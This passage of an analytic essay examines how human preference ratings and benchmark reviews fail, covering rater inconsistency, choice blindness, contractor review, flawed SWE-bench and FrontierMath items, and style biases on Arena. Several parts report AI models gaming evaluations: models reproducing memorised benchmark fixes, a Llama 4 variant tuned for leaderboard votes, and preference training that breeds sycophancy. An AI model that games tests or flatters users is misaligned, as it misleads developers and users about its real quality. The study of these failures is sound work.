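Here $\mu$ is how often careful judges prefer the stronger model, and $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, between 0 and 1. If $\mu$ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and a user who clicks at random picks it 50%. The company estimates $\eta_j$ from each user's record and trains only on votes from users who seem attentive.

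The company can get $\mu$ by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples. So in practice, a user counts as "attentive" if her overall choices resemble those labelers' choices. A user with unusual but sensible needs, who consistently prefers the weaker model's answers, would look like someone clicking at random. The company would discard her votes, much as a reviewer might count the plumber's correct choice about lead as an error.

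### Ratings with no preference behind them

A retest can also reveal ratings that don't seem to express any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such ratings are common enough to change how developers should treat human feedback. They draw on research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question when asked months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types and match the types to checks that could reveal them.

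| Type of response | How it comes about | How to detect it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires an answer | Repeat the item later and look for large swings on content that gives no reason for them | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | Change the wording but not the meaning, and see whether the score moves | Improve the question and interpret the rating with caution |
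| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | Reverse the order of the answers, and look for scores that make no sense, such as a high mark for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater holds a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully settled one | Check that ratings hold across time and wording and fit the rater's related judgments | Use it for training |

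The team measured how often raters contradict themselves in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful prompts were, both on 100-point scales. The team found pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. About 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

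The PluriHarms figure is probably too high. It covers seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the team expected one prompt to be rated more harmful than the other. A rater who correctly gave that prompt 20 points more would still count as inconsistent. The other three pairs are a better test because, in the team's judgment, they differ only in wording. In 16.7% of comparisons within those pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a request for dangerous steps at a nuclear reactor a harm score of 100 and a reworded version a score of 0. Three pairs are too few to estimate how often wording has such an effect elsewhere.

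For PRISM, the team classified 44 cases in which a person had given different scores to the same reply from the same model on separate occasions. It judged 25 of them to be non-attitudes. In one, a person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The team classed 14 cases as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or as evasive. Four cases were artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's question. Only one case looked like a genuine but unsettled preference.

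Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these proportions can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because the team picked only inconsistent cases. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment. All 44 cases had failed the same retest, so the team told them apart mainly by content, for instance by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about a greeting. The team then cites the link between generic content and non-attitudes as support for its scheme, but classifying cases by content almost guarantees that link. The rater who gave "Hello" a 10 may have lacked a preference or moved the slider carelessly. The team acknowledges that it can't observe what raters were thinking, but argues that inattention can't explain everything because the problem persists among people who pass attention checks.

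The PluriHarms team also tested whether the inconsistency affects results. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When the team removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract presents the 13.2 points as the effect of removing these raters, but its results section gives them as the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that gap.

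Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so their errors don't cancel out. Part of this difference may be mechanical. If a rater gives nearly every prompt a 100, her scores will rarely differ by 15 points, so she will look both strict and consistent however carefully she rates. The changed verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining raters were right. The team leaves open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

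Developers could reply that not every rating needs to express a settled view. If someone prefers answer A in 75% of contexts, a reward model can learn from that as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. Their objection concerns people with no preference at all, and choices that depend on wording or position. Random choices mostly waste money, but if a phrase sways most raters the same way, the reward model can learn to score answers based on that phrase.

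The retest after three days is weak evidence that clear differences in quality produce stable judgments, a view Ghafouri and colleagues share. If most training pairs differ clearly in quality, the problem is fairly limited. But a difference can be clear to raters and still mislead them. The raters who chose the long answer about lead would probably choose it again next week, because it would still look more thorough.

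### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for an option they rejected. In the original experiments, people picked the more attractive of two faces, then explained their choice while looking at the one they had rejected. They noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

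Wu repeated the procedure with AI answers. Each of the 50 participants read 20 pairs of short responses and picked the better one in each pair. After ten of these choices, the next page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. In four of the ten cases, it showed the response the participant had rejected. Participants explicitly objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 didn't object to any.

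The reasons people wrote make the 91% result less dramatic. In 69 trials, the reason fitted the response the person had originally chosen, so they probably still remembered something about it. In another 71, the reason was too vague to match either response, such as "Good response. I like it". In 42 trials, or 21%, the reason clearly drew on the swapped response. One participant had picked an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. AI models did most of the sorting into these groups, with some manual checking, so the split is less certain than the number of objections.

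Some participants may have noticed a swap and decided not to mention it. Wu counted 40% as showing some awareness of the manipulation, and several described it afterwards although they had objected to none of their swaps. The effect on a company would be much the same whether raters missed an error or kept quiet about it, since the company only learns about errors that raters report.

The experiment suggests that raters can't be relied on to catch a software fault that mixes up "chosen" and "rejected" after they click. It doesn't show that 91% of preference data is wrong or that the original choices were random, because the participants chose before the swap. A company that records the click has the rater's original choice, whatever the rater writes later. Wu also notes that professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot.

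Replacing people with AI judges wouldn't clearly solve this. Wu told fifteen AI models, most of them small or well behind today's best, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but some seemed to be relying on the reasons they had just written. When the conversation included DeepSeek-R1's choice but not its reasons, the model accepted the false statement in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%. In a separate test, Wu stated each model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better. The typical model then switched more than 90% of the time.

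The experiment is most relevant to the comments that companies collect with raters' scores. In Wu's study, the reasons people gave after an unnoticed swap were about as long as their ordinary ones and took about as long to write. A reviewer may therefore be wrong to take a fluent, specific comment as a sign that the rater judged carefully. The comment may describe what the rater sees on the screen and leave out why she made her choice. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose. A reviewer could then check the choice against those criteria, but would still need to know whether they were the right ones for the person who asked the question.

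## Reviewing raters' work: what a second look catches and misses

Agreement statistics measure how much raters differ, but someone still has to look at individual ratings and decide which ones to keep. Companies test raters before hiring them, slip checks into their daily work and pay reviewers to read what the raters hand in. All these checks compare a rater's judgment with someone else's, so they can catch an error only if the reviewer or the answer key is right about that item.

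### From the first test to removal

PLLuM, a family of Polish language models that six Polish research institutions built with government money, is a well-documented example. The project collected human preferences from September 2024, according to *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025). About 40% of the raters came from inside the project, and an outside contractor supplied the rest.

Seventy people applied to be outside raters. For the screening test, they scored a model's answers, corrected flawed ones, wrote better ones and explained their low scores. The project chose people whose scores matched its reference scores, who gave clear reasons and who knew the subject. A test like this can detect poor language skills or a misunderstanding of the task, but candidates know that someone is watching, and the test can't detect the fatigue that sets in after a month of work.

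Every rater then judged 100 samples that experts had already labelled. The project gave each rater a report, discussed difficult cases with the group, and admitted only those who agreed with the experts often enough. Companies can also hide questions with known answers, often called golden questions, among ordinary tasks, so that raters don't know which ones are tests.

Suppose a company hides ten pairs of responses with known correct choices in a rater's work and requires the rater to get eight right. Someone who clicks at random will pass about 5% of the time, while a careful rater who is right 90% of the time will pass about 93% of the time, so the check is good at catching carelessness. But a rater who always picks the longer response will also pass if it is the correct choice in eight of the ten pairs. To catch that rater, the company has to include at least three pairs in which the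 longer response is the wrong choice. The answer key also has to be correct. If the person who wrote it believed that boiling removes lead from water, a plumber who knew it doesn't would fail that item, and raters who shared the mistake would pass it.

Once the main work began, senior reviewers spot-checked every batch. They looked for extreme scores, too many ties, different treatment of similar examples and signs of tiredness. Spot checks are best at finding frequent faults. If a rater submits 400 ratings and 40 are careless, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If she approved dangerous advice in only four, the chance of sampling any of those is about 19%. The reviewer would still have to recognise the danger.

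The PLLuM reviewers considered causes other than rater error when they saw unusual patterns. If a rater skipped unusually many items, they checked how hard the items were and how much work the rater had. If similar prompts got contradictory ratings, they looked for gaps in the guidelines. They passed difficult cases, such as questions about bias or current events, to an ethics lead or language experts. Scripts then removed pairs with a missing answer or two identical answers, a check that catches clerical errors but not bad judgment.

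A mistake that reviewers miss can do more damage than its share of the ratings suggests. PLLuM raters often ranked four answers at once, and the project turned each ranking into as many as six pairs for training. A false answer ranked first among four would count as the better answer in three of those pairs. The project got 55,067 pairs from 8,757 rankings.

It got another 2,307 pairs from separate scores on seven qualities, including correctness, fluency and helpfulness, and took the answer with the higher average as the better one. Suppose a rater knows that the long answer about lead is false and gives it 1 for correctness, but 5 for each of the other six qualities. She gives the short answer 5 for correctness and a total of 25 for the other six. The long answer wins by 31 points to 30. A reviewer could check all fourteen scores, find nothing to correct, and still let the wrong answer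 into the training data as the preferred one. Kocoń and colleagues planned to exclude pairs with the lowest score for correctness or helpfulness from later versions. That would remove this pair, but not if the rater had given the false answer a 2 for correctness.

### What a second reader adds

In a second review, another person judges the same item. How much this helps depends on whether the two people overlook the same things. Suppose that a share $c$ of flawed answers look fine to anyone who has the reviewer's guidelines, time and information. Each person overlooks any other flaw with probability $m$, independently of everyone else. After $k$ people have looked, the share of flaws that nobody has caught is

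$$c + (1-c)\,m^k.$$

If $c$ is 0.2 and $m$ is 0.3, one person misses 44% of the flaws, two people miss 27% and three miss 22%. Adding more people never brings the figure below 20%. To get lower, the company has to give reviewers something the raters lacked, such as a reference answer or an hour to look things up, and the reviewer who approved the long answer about lead had neither.

The reviewer also saw the rater's choice and comment before judging the answers. It's easier to agree with a plausible comment than to start again, so a reviewer who sees the rating first may add even less than the formula suggests. A company can avoid this by hiding the rating until the reviewer has chosen.

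When the rater and the reviewer disagree, a third person, the adjudicator, can decide which of them is right. This works well when only one of them missed something. But if the adjudicator sees only disagreements, she never sees the mistakes that both of them made. Sending her a random sample of the items they agreed on would show how common such mistakes are, provided that she knows more than they do.

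The last step is to remove raters whose work keeps failing review. This protects the data from people who click at random, but the company can also lose people like the plumber.

### Raters who use AI or choose badly on purpose

Reviewers also have to decide whether raters did the work themselves. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media report, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. The contractors are not allowed to use AI for their work, and two of the three said people had lost their jobs for doing so. A contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

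According to one of the documents, reviewers aren't allowed to use AI-detection tools, because the tools are unreliable, or to use AI themselves, even to check their grammar. To spot raters who use AI, they look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work finished very quickly, and they must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They aren't allowed to tell a rater why they suspect her, since she could then hide her AI use better.

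The caution about single clues makes sense. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters use AI, and a reviewer correctly suspects 40 of them but also 5% of the honest ones. He will then accuse about 48 honest people along with the 40 who broke the rule. Keeping his reasons secret makes the check harder to evade, but an honest rater will also find it harder to show that the reviewer is wrong.

A rater who uses AI may do well on every other check. A good model will probably get the known-answer items right and write a fluent comment, and two raters who consult the same model will tend to agree. The company's quality figures could rise while it collects fewer human judgments, and it could have bought AI ratings far more cheaply. The substitution is worse in an evaluation, because the company believes people preferred its new model when the choices partly came from another model.

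One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time" and that "tons" of them had been caught in a group of thousands. If the accounts are true, some raters use AI and some lose their work over it, but the accounts don't show how many. "Tons" could mean 1% of the group or 20%. Contractors hear about colleagues who get caught, some of whom may be innocent, but not about those who get away with it. One of them also said that when people post an example in a Slack channel and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes. But somebody already suspected those examples, and the people who reply usually can't know whether they are AI. Some projects have more than 10,000 contractors, and the handful who speak to a reporter may not resemble the rest. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, told him that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI, but that doesn't show how often this happens.

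A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose and otherwise chose at random without paying attention. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which quotes more of the interview, reports that the contractor doubted the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

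That is probably right for an isolated saboteur. If honest raters pick the better answer 75% of the time and one rater in a hundred reverses every choice, the overall figure falls to 74.5%. If one in ten does, it falls to 70%. Such a rater would also do much worse than chance on items with known answers, so the company should notice. But a person who can reliably recognise the worst answer can also recognise the best one, and may choose it whenever an item looks like a test. The interview is good evidence that sabotage is possible but almost no evidence of how common it is.

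### When passing review becomes the job

Most raters have no wish to damage a model, but to be paid and keep getting work, they have to finish on time and pass review. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from the Communications Workers of America, describes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. The median reported wage was $15 an hour. More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated time felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without work.

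AWU-CWA, a union that represents such workers, ran the survey with the advocacy group TechEquity. Both argue for the right to bargain collectively, so they have an interest in showing that conditions are poor. Workers with complaints may also have been more likely to respond. The 87% is therefore not a reliable estimate for all raters, and it reflects whether workers felt they had too little time, not how many of their ratings were wrong. But workers are in a good position to know whether they had time to check a claim.

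A rater given five minutes for the comparison about lead would earn $1.25 at the survey's median wage. If she spends four more unpaid minutes looking up whether boiling removes lead, her hourly rate drops to $8.33. Like the plumber, she may also fail review for giving the correct rating.

Some employers also withhold pay for a task that runs over its time. A communications expert, interviewed by Bianet under the name Victoria, said this happened to her after a client sharply cut the time for each task. The project also tripled its workforce, and she went from billing 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. She said team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines, and her colleagues worried that one badly rated task could end their work. Raters in that position are safer guessing what a reviewer will approve than defending an unusual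 choice.

Working conditions vary. International Business Times Australia mentions reports of pay above $50 an hour on some assignments. Another worker told Bianet that he spent two years on a Yandex project with team leaders he trusted, although it ended without notice. Companies that pay by the hour also have a fair reason to set time limits, since some people would otherwise take as long as they liked.

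A well-meant limit on discards can lead raters to guess. PLLuM's raters could discard an item that needed specialised knowledge or that they couldn't verify with a reasonable internet search, but the project capped discards at 5% for scoring tasks. A rater who couldn't judge 10% of her items would have to guess on half of those to stay within the cap. The cap for ranking tasks was 40%, which let raters discard far more of the items they couldn't judge.

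Reviewers, like raters, are often contractors. If a company pays them by the item, they earn more by approving a plausible rating than by spending ten minutes showing that it's wrong. Every rating can then pass review without anyone finding out which answer was better.

### SWE-bench Verified: three developers per problem

Developers also rely on human review to decide which test items to trust when they compare models. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The model gets a bug report and the program's code, but not the tests used to check its fix. Those tests come from the people who originally fixed the bug, and some of the tests reject good fixes.

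OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such problems. The company hired 93 software developers, who first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that its engineers had labelled. Three developers then separately examined each of 1,699 problems and scored its faults from 0 to 3. OpenAI dropped any problem that at least one of the three gave a 2 or a 3, which removed 68.3% of them, and kept 500 of the rest.

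This was a strict procedure, and outsiders trusted it. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that only 5% to 10% of the remaining problems were flawed. They relied partly on the three-person screening. They also examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five leading systems had solved, judged 14 invalid, and extrapolated from that result.

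OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported many more flaws. The company picked 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 49 of the problems, the tests required details of the fix that the problem didn't specify. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for things outside the problem's description. One set covered three faults that its writers had fixed at once, but the problem described only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven problems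 had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% does not apply to all 500 problems. The audit covered problems that models often fail, which are the most likely to have tests that reject correct fixes. If every problem outside the audit was sound, 16.4% of the full set was flawed, which is still well above Brand and Denain's estimate. The audit was also likely to miss tests that accept wrong fixes, because models would usually pass those problems. OpenAI also had an interest in finding flawed tests, since they offer a flattering explanation for its model's failures. But readers can check both examples against the published problems.

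The 2024 screening still did a lot of good, removing about 1,160 problems. If all of those were flawed, the developers missed only about 7% of the flaws that they or the later auditors found. Three people who each independently overlooked 40% of flaws would all miss about that same share, so the totals alone don't prove that the developers tended to overlook the same flaws. The real share of missed flaws was probably higher, because OpenAI expected the strict rule to remove some good problems and nobody audited the other 362.

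The two examples suggest why some flaws were hard to see. Someone who reads the original fix next to its tests may find the name `get_annotation` natural, because the fix uses it. The flaw becomes obvious when the tests reject a correct fix that uses another name. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only a third of the selected problems, so there were fewer good alternative fixes to learn from than in 2026, when models were producing many of them.

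Because of these flaws, a very high score can be a sign that a model has seen the answers. If the 82 problems really were impossible to solve fairly, a model could score at most 83.6% without having seen the answers, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. While solving one of them, the model recalled release notes that mentioned a detail required by the tests but missing from the problem. All three models OpenAI tested, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some problems.

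OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer test's 731 public problems are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 of them as broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each problem, identified 249. The engineers had to form their own view before seeing the automatic analysis, which avoids the problem that arises when reviewers read the rating first. But they looked only at problems the filter had flagged, so they could not catch any flaws it missed.

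The engineers often found tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The best model passed 80.3% of the problems and failed only about 144, so if at least 200 problems are broken, it passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of those passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

### FrontierMath: from one error in twenty to 42%

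Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. Mathematicians write the problems, and other mathematicians check that each one is clear and its answer correct. Epoch AI also had a random sample reviewed a second time and found errors in about one problem in twenty.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a note on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were right but planned a thorough human review. A month later it released a new version, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These 147 problems made up 42% of the original 350.

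The 42% covers the whole set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, so picking problems that models fail can't have inflated it. The earlier figure of one in twenty came from a random sample, so biased selection doesn't explain why it was so low either. Epoch AI may have counted smaller errors the second time. If not, the first reviewers must have missed most of the errors in the problems they checked.

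A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who reads the author's solution and finds each step plausible can miss an error that solving the problem would have revealed. Having an AI model work out its own answers can at least show which answers in the key need rechecking.

Some errors were easier to find. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the first example problem Epoch AI published made no sense as written. The problem's author confirmed that it contained a nonsensical formula and thanked the person who had noticed. Apparently nobody had reported the error before, although the problem was public.

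## Surface features that raters mistake for quality

The faulty FrontierMath example may have gone unreported because it looked like mathematics and few readers had a reason to work through it. Raters often judge ordinary answers by appearance too. Checking a claim takes time, but length, neat formatting, a confident tone and agreement with the user are obvious immediately. If raters treat these features as signs of quality, a model can score higher by writing answers that have more of them.

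### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Some hidden instructions told the models to write either authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic. Others asked for technical language or for words a child would understand. One group of crowdworkers scored the outputs for quality from 1 to 5, and another marked specific errors. The researchers also carefully checked 300 of the 1,500 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

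| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.95 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.75 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 3.84 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 3.25 |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 3.86 |

The crowdworkers found the most errors in cautious answers and the fewest in assertive ones, but the researchers found errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about 9% of the errors in assertive answers, compared with 57% in cautious ones. The researchers had instructed them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. But the crowdworkers earned 60p for checking two answers, and their median pay was just over £13 an hour, which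 suggests they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

These percentages are rough because the researchers checked about 60 answers for each instruction, and the figures for cautious and assertive answers are based on around 6 and 14 faulty answers, respectively. The crowdworkers may also have noticed more errors than the table shows. In an earlier experiment, the team used the most common verdict on each answer. If it did so here too, the table would leave out any error that only one of four people spotted.

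The assertive instruction raised the average quality score by only 0.09 points. The cautious one lowered it by 0.8, but it also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% (the error rates in the table leave these out) and tended to make answers shorter, so raters had good reasons for some of the low scores. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68 across all the answers, but this doesn't show whether a confident tone raised the scores or better answers sounded more confident.

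Technical language was less misleading. Raters preferred it to simple language, and the researchers found somewhat fewer factual errors in it, though the difference could be due to chance. But it hid repetition. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of the technical answers, while the crowdworkers found it in 3.2%.

A bad first impression can mislead raters too. In the earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with the wrong prompts. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the prompt doesn't affect whether a statement is true. So other flaws may influence raters' accuracy scores even when they are asked to score accuracy separately.

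All five models date from 2023, and the gaps may differ for today's models, which write more fluently and make different mistakes. Scale AI's 2025 *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* found that users comparing newer models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1, still had strong preferences about length and formatting. It didn't measure whether a confident tone made those users miss errors.

### Formatting and matched pairs

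The most direct way to measure the effect of a feature is to make two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature. The company shows raters both versions, randomizes which one is on the left, and counts how often they choose each. If the feature has no effect, raters should choose each version about half the time. Changing only one feature is hard, as the refusals in the cautious answers show.

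*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared how people and AI judges respond to markdown, the codes that produce headers, bullets and bold text. Two people each read 30 pairs of responses, each with one markdown response, and said which they would rather read and use. They picked the markdown response 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges picked it between 17 and 40 percentage points more often than the people did.

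The human result is too uncertain to show that people prefer markdown. It comes from 60 verdicts, and one of the two readers was the paper's first author. Treating the verdicts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 69%. Reliably distinguishing a true preference of 57% from no preference would take about 400 independent verdicts.

The paper defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers don't share. That definition works for checking whether an AI judge can stand in for people, but it excludes any weakness that all human readers share. A company that corrects its AI judge to match people will copy their weaknesses along with their good judgment.

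### Length and Arena's style control

The people who run Arena, the public voting site, can't make matched pairs out of votes that visitors have already cast. They can use regression to estimate how much each feature contributed to those votes. Arena's ordinary score for a model comes from the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model a strength and finds the strengths that best explain who won. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) described how the site had added style to the calculation:

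$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ is the difference in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ is the weight that voters give to this difference. For length, $z$ starts as

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}.$$

This makes the difference relative, so a 20-token gap counts as about 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled each feature to make the weights comparable.

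Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249. The weights for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. If one unit on the rescaled measure is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an equally strong model's answer would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists. So a company that controls for lists alone will attribute part of the effect of length to lists.

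The new calculation changed several models' positions on the overall leaderboard. (Several models were tied for sixth place.)

| Model | Ordinary rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for markdown | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
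| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped, while Anthropic's Claude models rose. On harder prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh. LMSYS also says Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its own tables show it sixth overall both times and rising only from fourth to third on harder prompts. ChatGPT-4o stayed first, so its lead evidently didn't depend on length and markdown.

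GPT-4o-mini's high rank on Chatbot Arena surprised people who expected a small, cheap model to do worse. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined individual votes and noted that GPT-4o-mini used a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused too many requests. Style control adjusts for the lists but not for the refusals. It probably shouldn't adjust for refusals, because a user who gets no answer has a real reason to vote for the other model.

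The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, and its answers are typically one unit longer. With LMSYS's weight for length, the adjusted win rate is about 54%. That is fair if the extra text is padding, but not if it explains the steps that led to a correct result. LMSYS acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning, for example, can increase both length and quality, and it planned randomised trials to separate the two.

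A feature that isn't measured still counts towards a model's strength, as tone did in the 2024 version. In April 2025, Arena used an AI model to classify each response's tone, and added tone and emojis to the calculation. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures are also observational, so cheerful responses may have won partly because they were better in other ways.

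Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records more such adjustments. In August 2025, Arena went back to the ordinary calculation for its search leaderboard because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, it began counting votes from a new format, in which visitors compare two models in the middle of a conversation. Arena now corrects for two biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies.

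### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length because it requires knowing what the user believes and whether that belief is true. Hosking and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that training models to satisfy human preferences can make them more sycophantic and less truthful. That result concerns the trained model rather than the raters. To measure how much raters favor answers that agree with the user, a company could vary the user's stated belief and keep the answers the same.

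A company could test whether raters favor answers that agree with the user's stated belief. It could show them a correct and a false answer about whether boiling water removes lead, first with a neutral question and then with one that adds, "I'm fairly sure boiling gets rid of lead." If 30% of raters choose the false answer with the neutral question and 45% with the other, the stated belief has added 15 percentage points. But paid raters who don't hold the belief have no personal reason to enjoy seeing it confirmed, so the test should include people who do. The company would have to ask raters what they believe before showing them either answer.

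A regression on existing votes would have trouble detecting users' preference for answers that agree with them. Most users are right about many things, so an answer that agrees with them is often also correct. The company would have to separate the votes where the user was right from those where the user was wrong, which takes the careful fact-checking that ratings were supposed to avoid.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

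In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental took second place on the leaderboard of the site then called LMArena, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The version of Maverick that people could download was a different one. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, added the downloadable version to the site and said it was updating its policies.

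According to Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, the model answered "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, and never gave a simple answer. When Arena controlled for tone and emojis, the model and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes on the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. Someone choosing answers by coin flip would disagree with about half, if there were no ties. The 52% could mean that Arena's voters were judging almost at random, that Surge AI was looking for something quite different from what they wanted, or that it picked unusual votes. Surge AI also competes with free public voting as a source of ratings, so its disagreement alone is weak evidence that the voters were wrong.

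Visitors to Arena did prefer the experimental model's responses, which earned it a high rank, but anyone who chose Maverick because of that rank would have got a different model. Arena (2026) now requires providers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they will publish. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

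### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went beyond one model. It reported 27 anonymous variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. A provider could test many variants privately and publish only the one with the best score.

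Testing several variants and publishing only the best score raises the published score even if the variants are identical, because each score contains some luck and the provider keeps the luckiest. If the scores vary around the same average with a standard deviation of $s$, the best of ten will be about $1.5s$ too high on average, and the best of fifty about $2.2s$.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The team's simulation suggested larger gains, but the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since testing more variants should never lower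 the expected best score.

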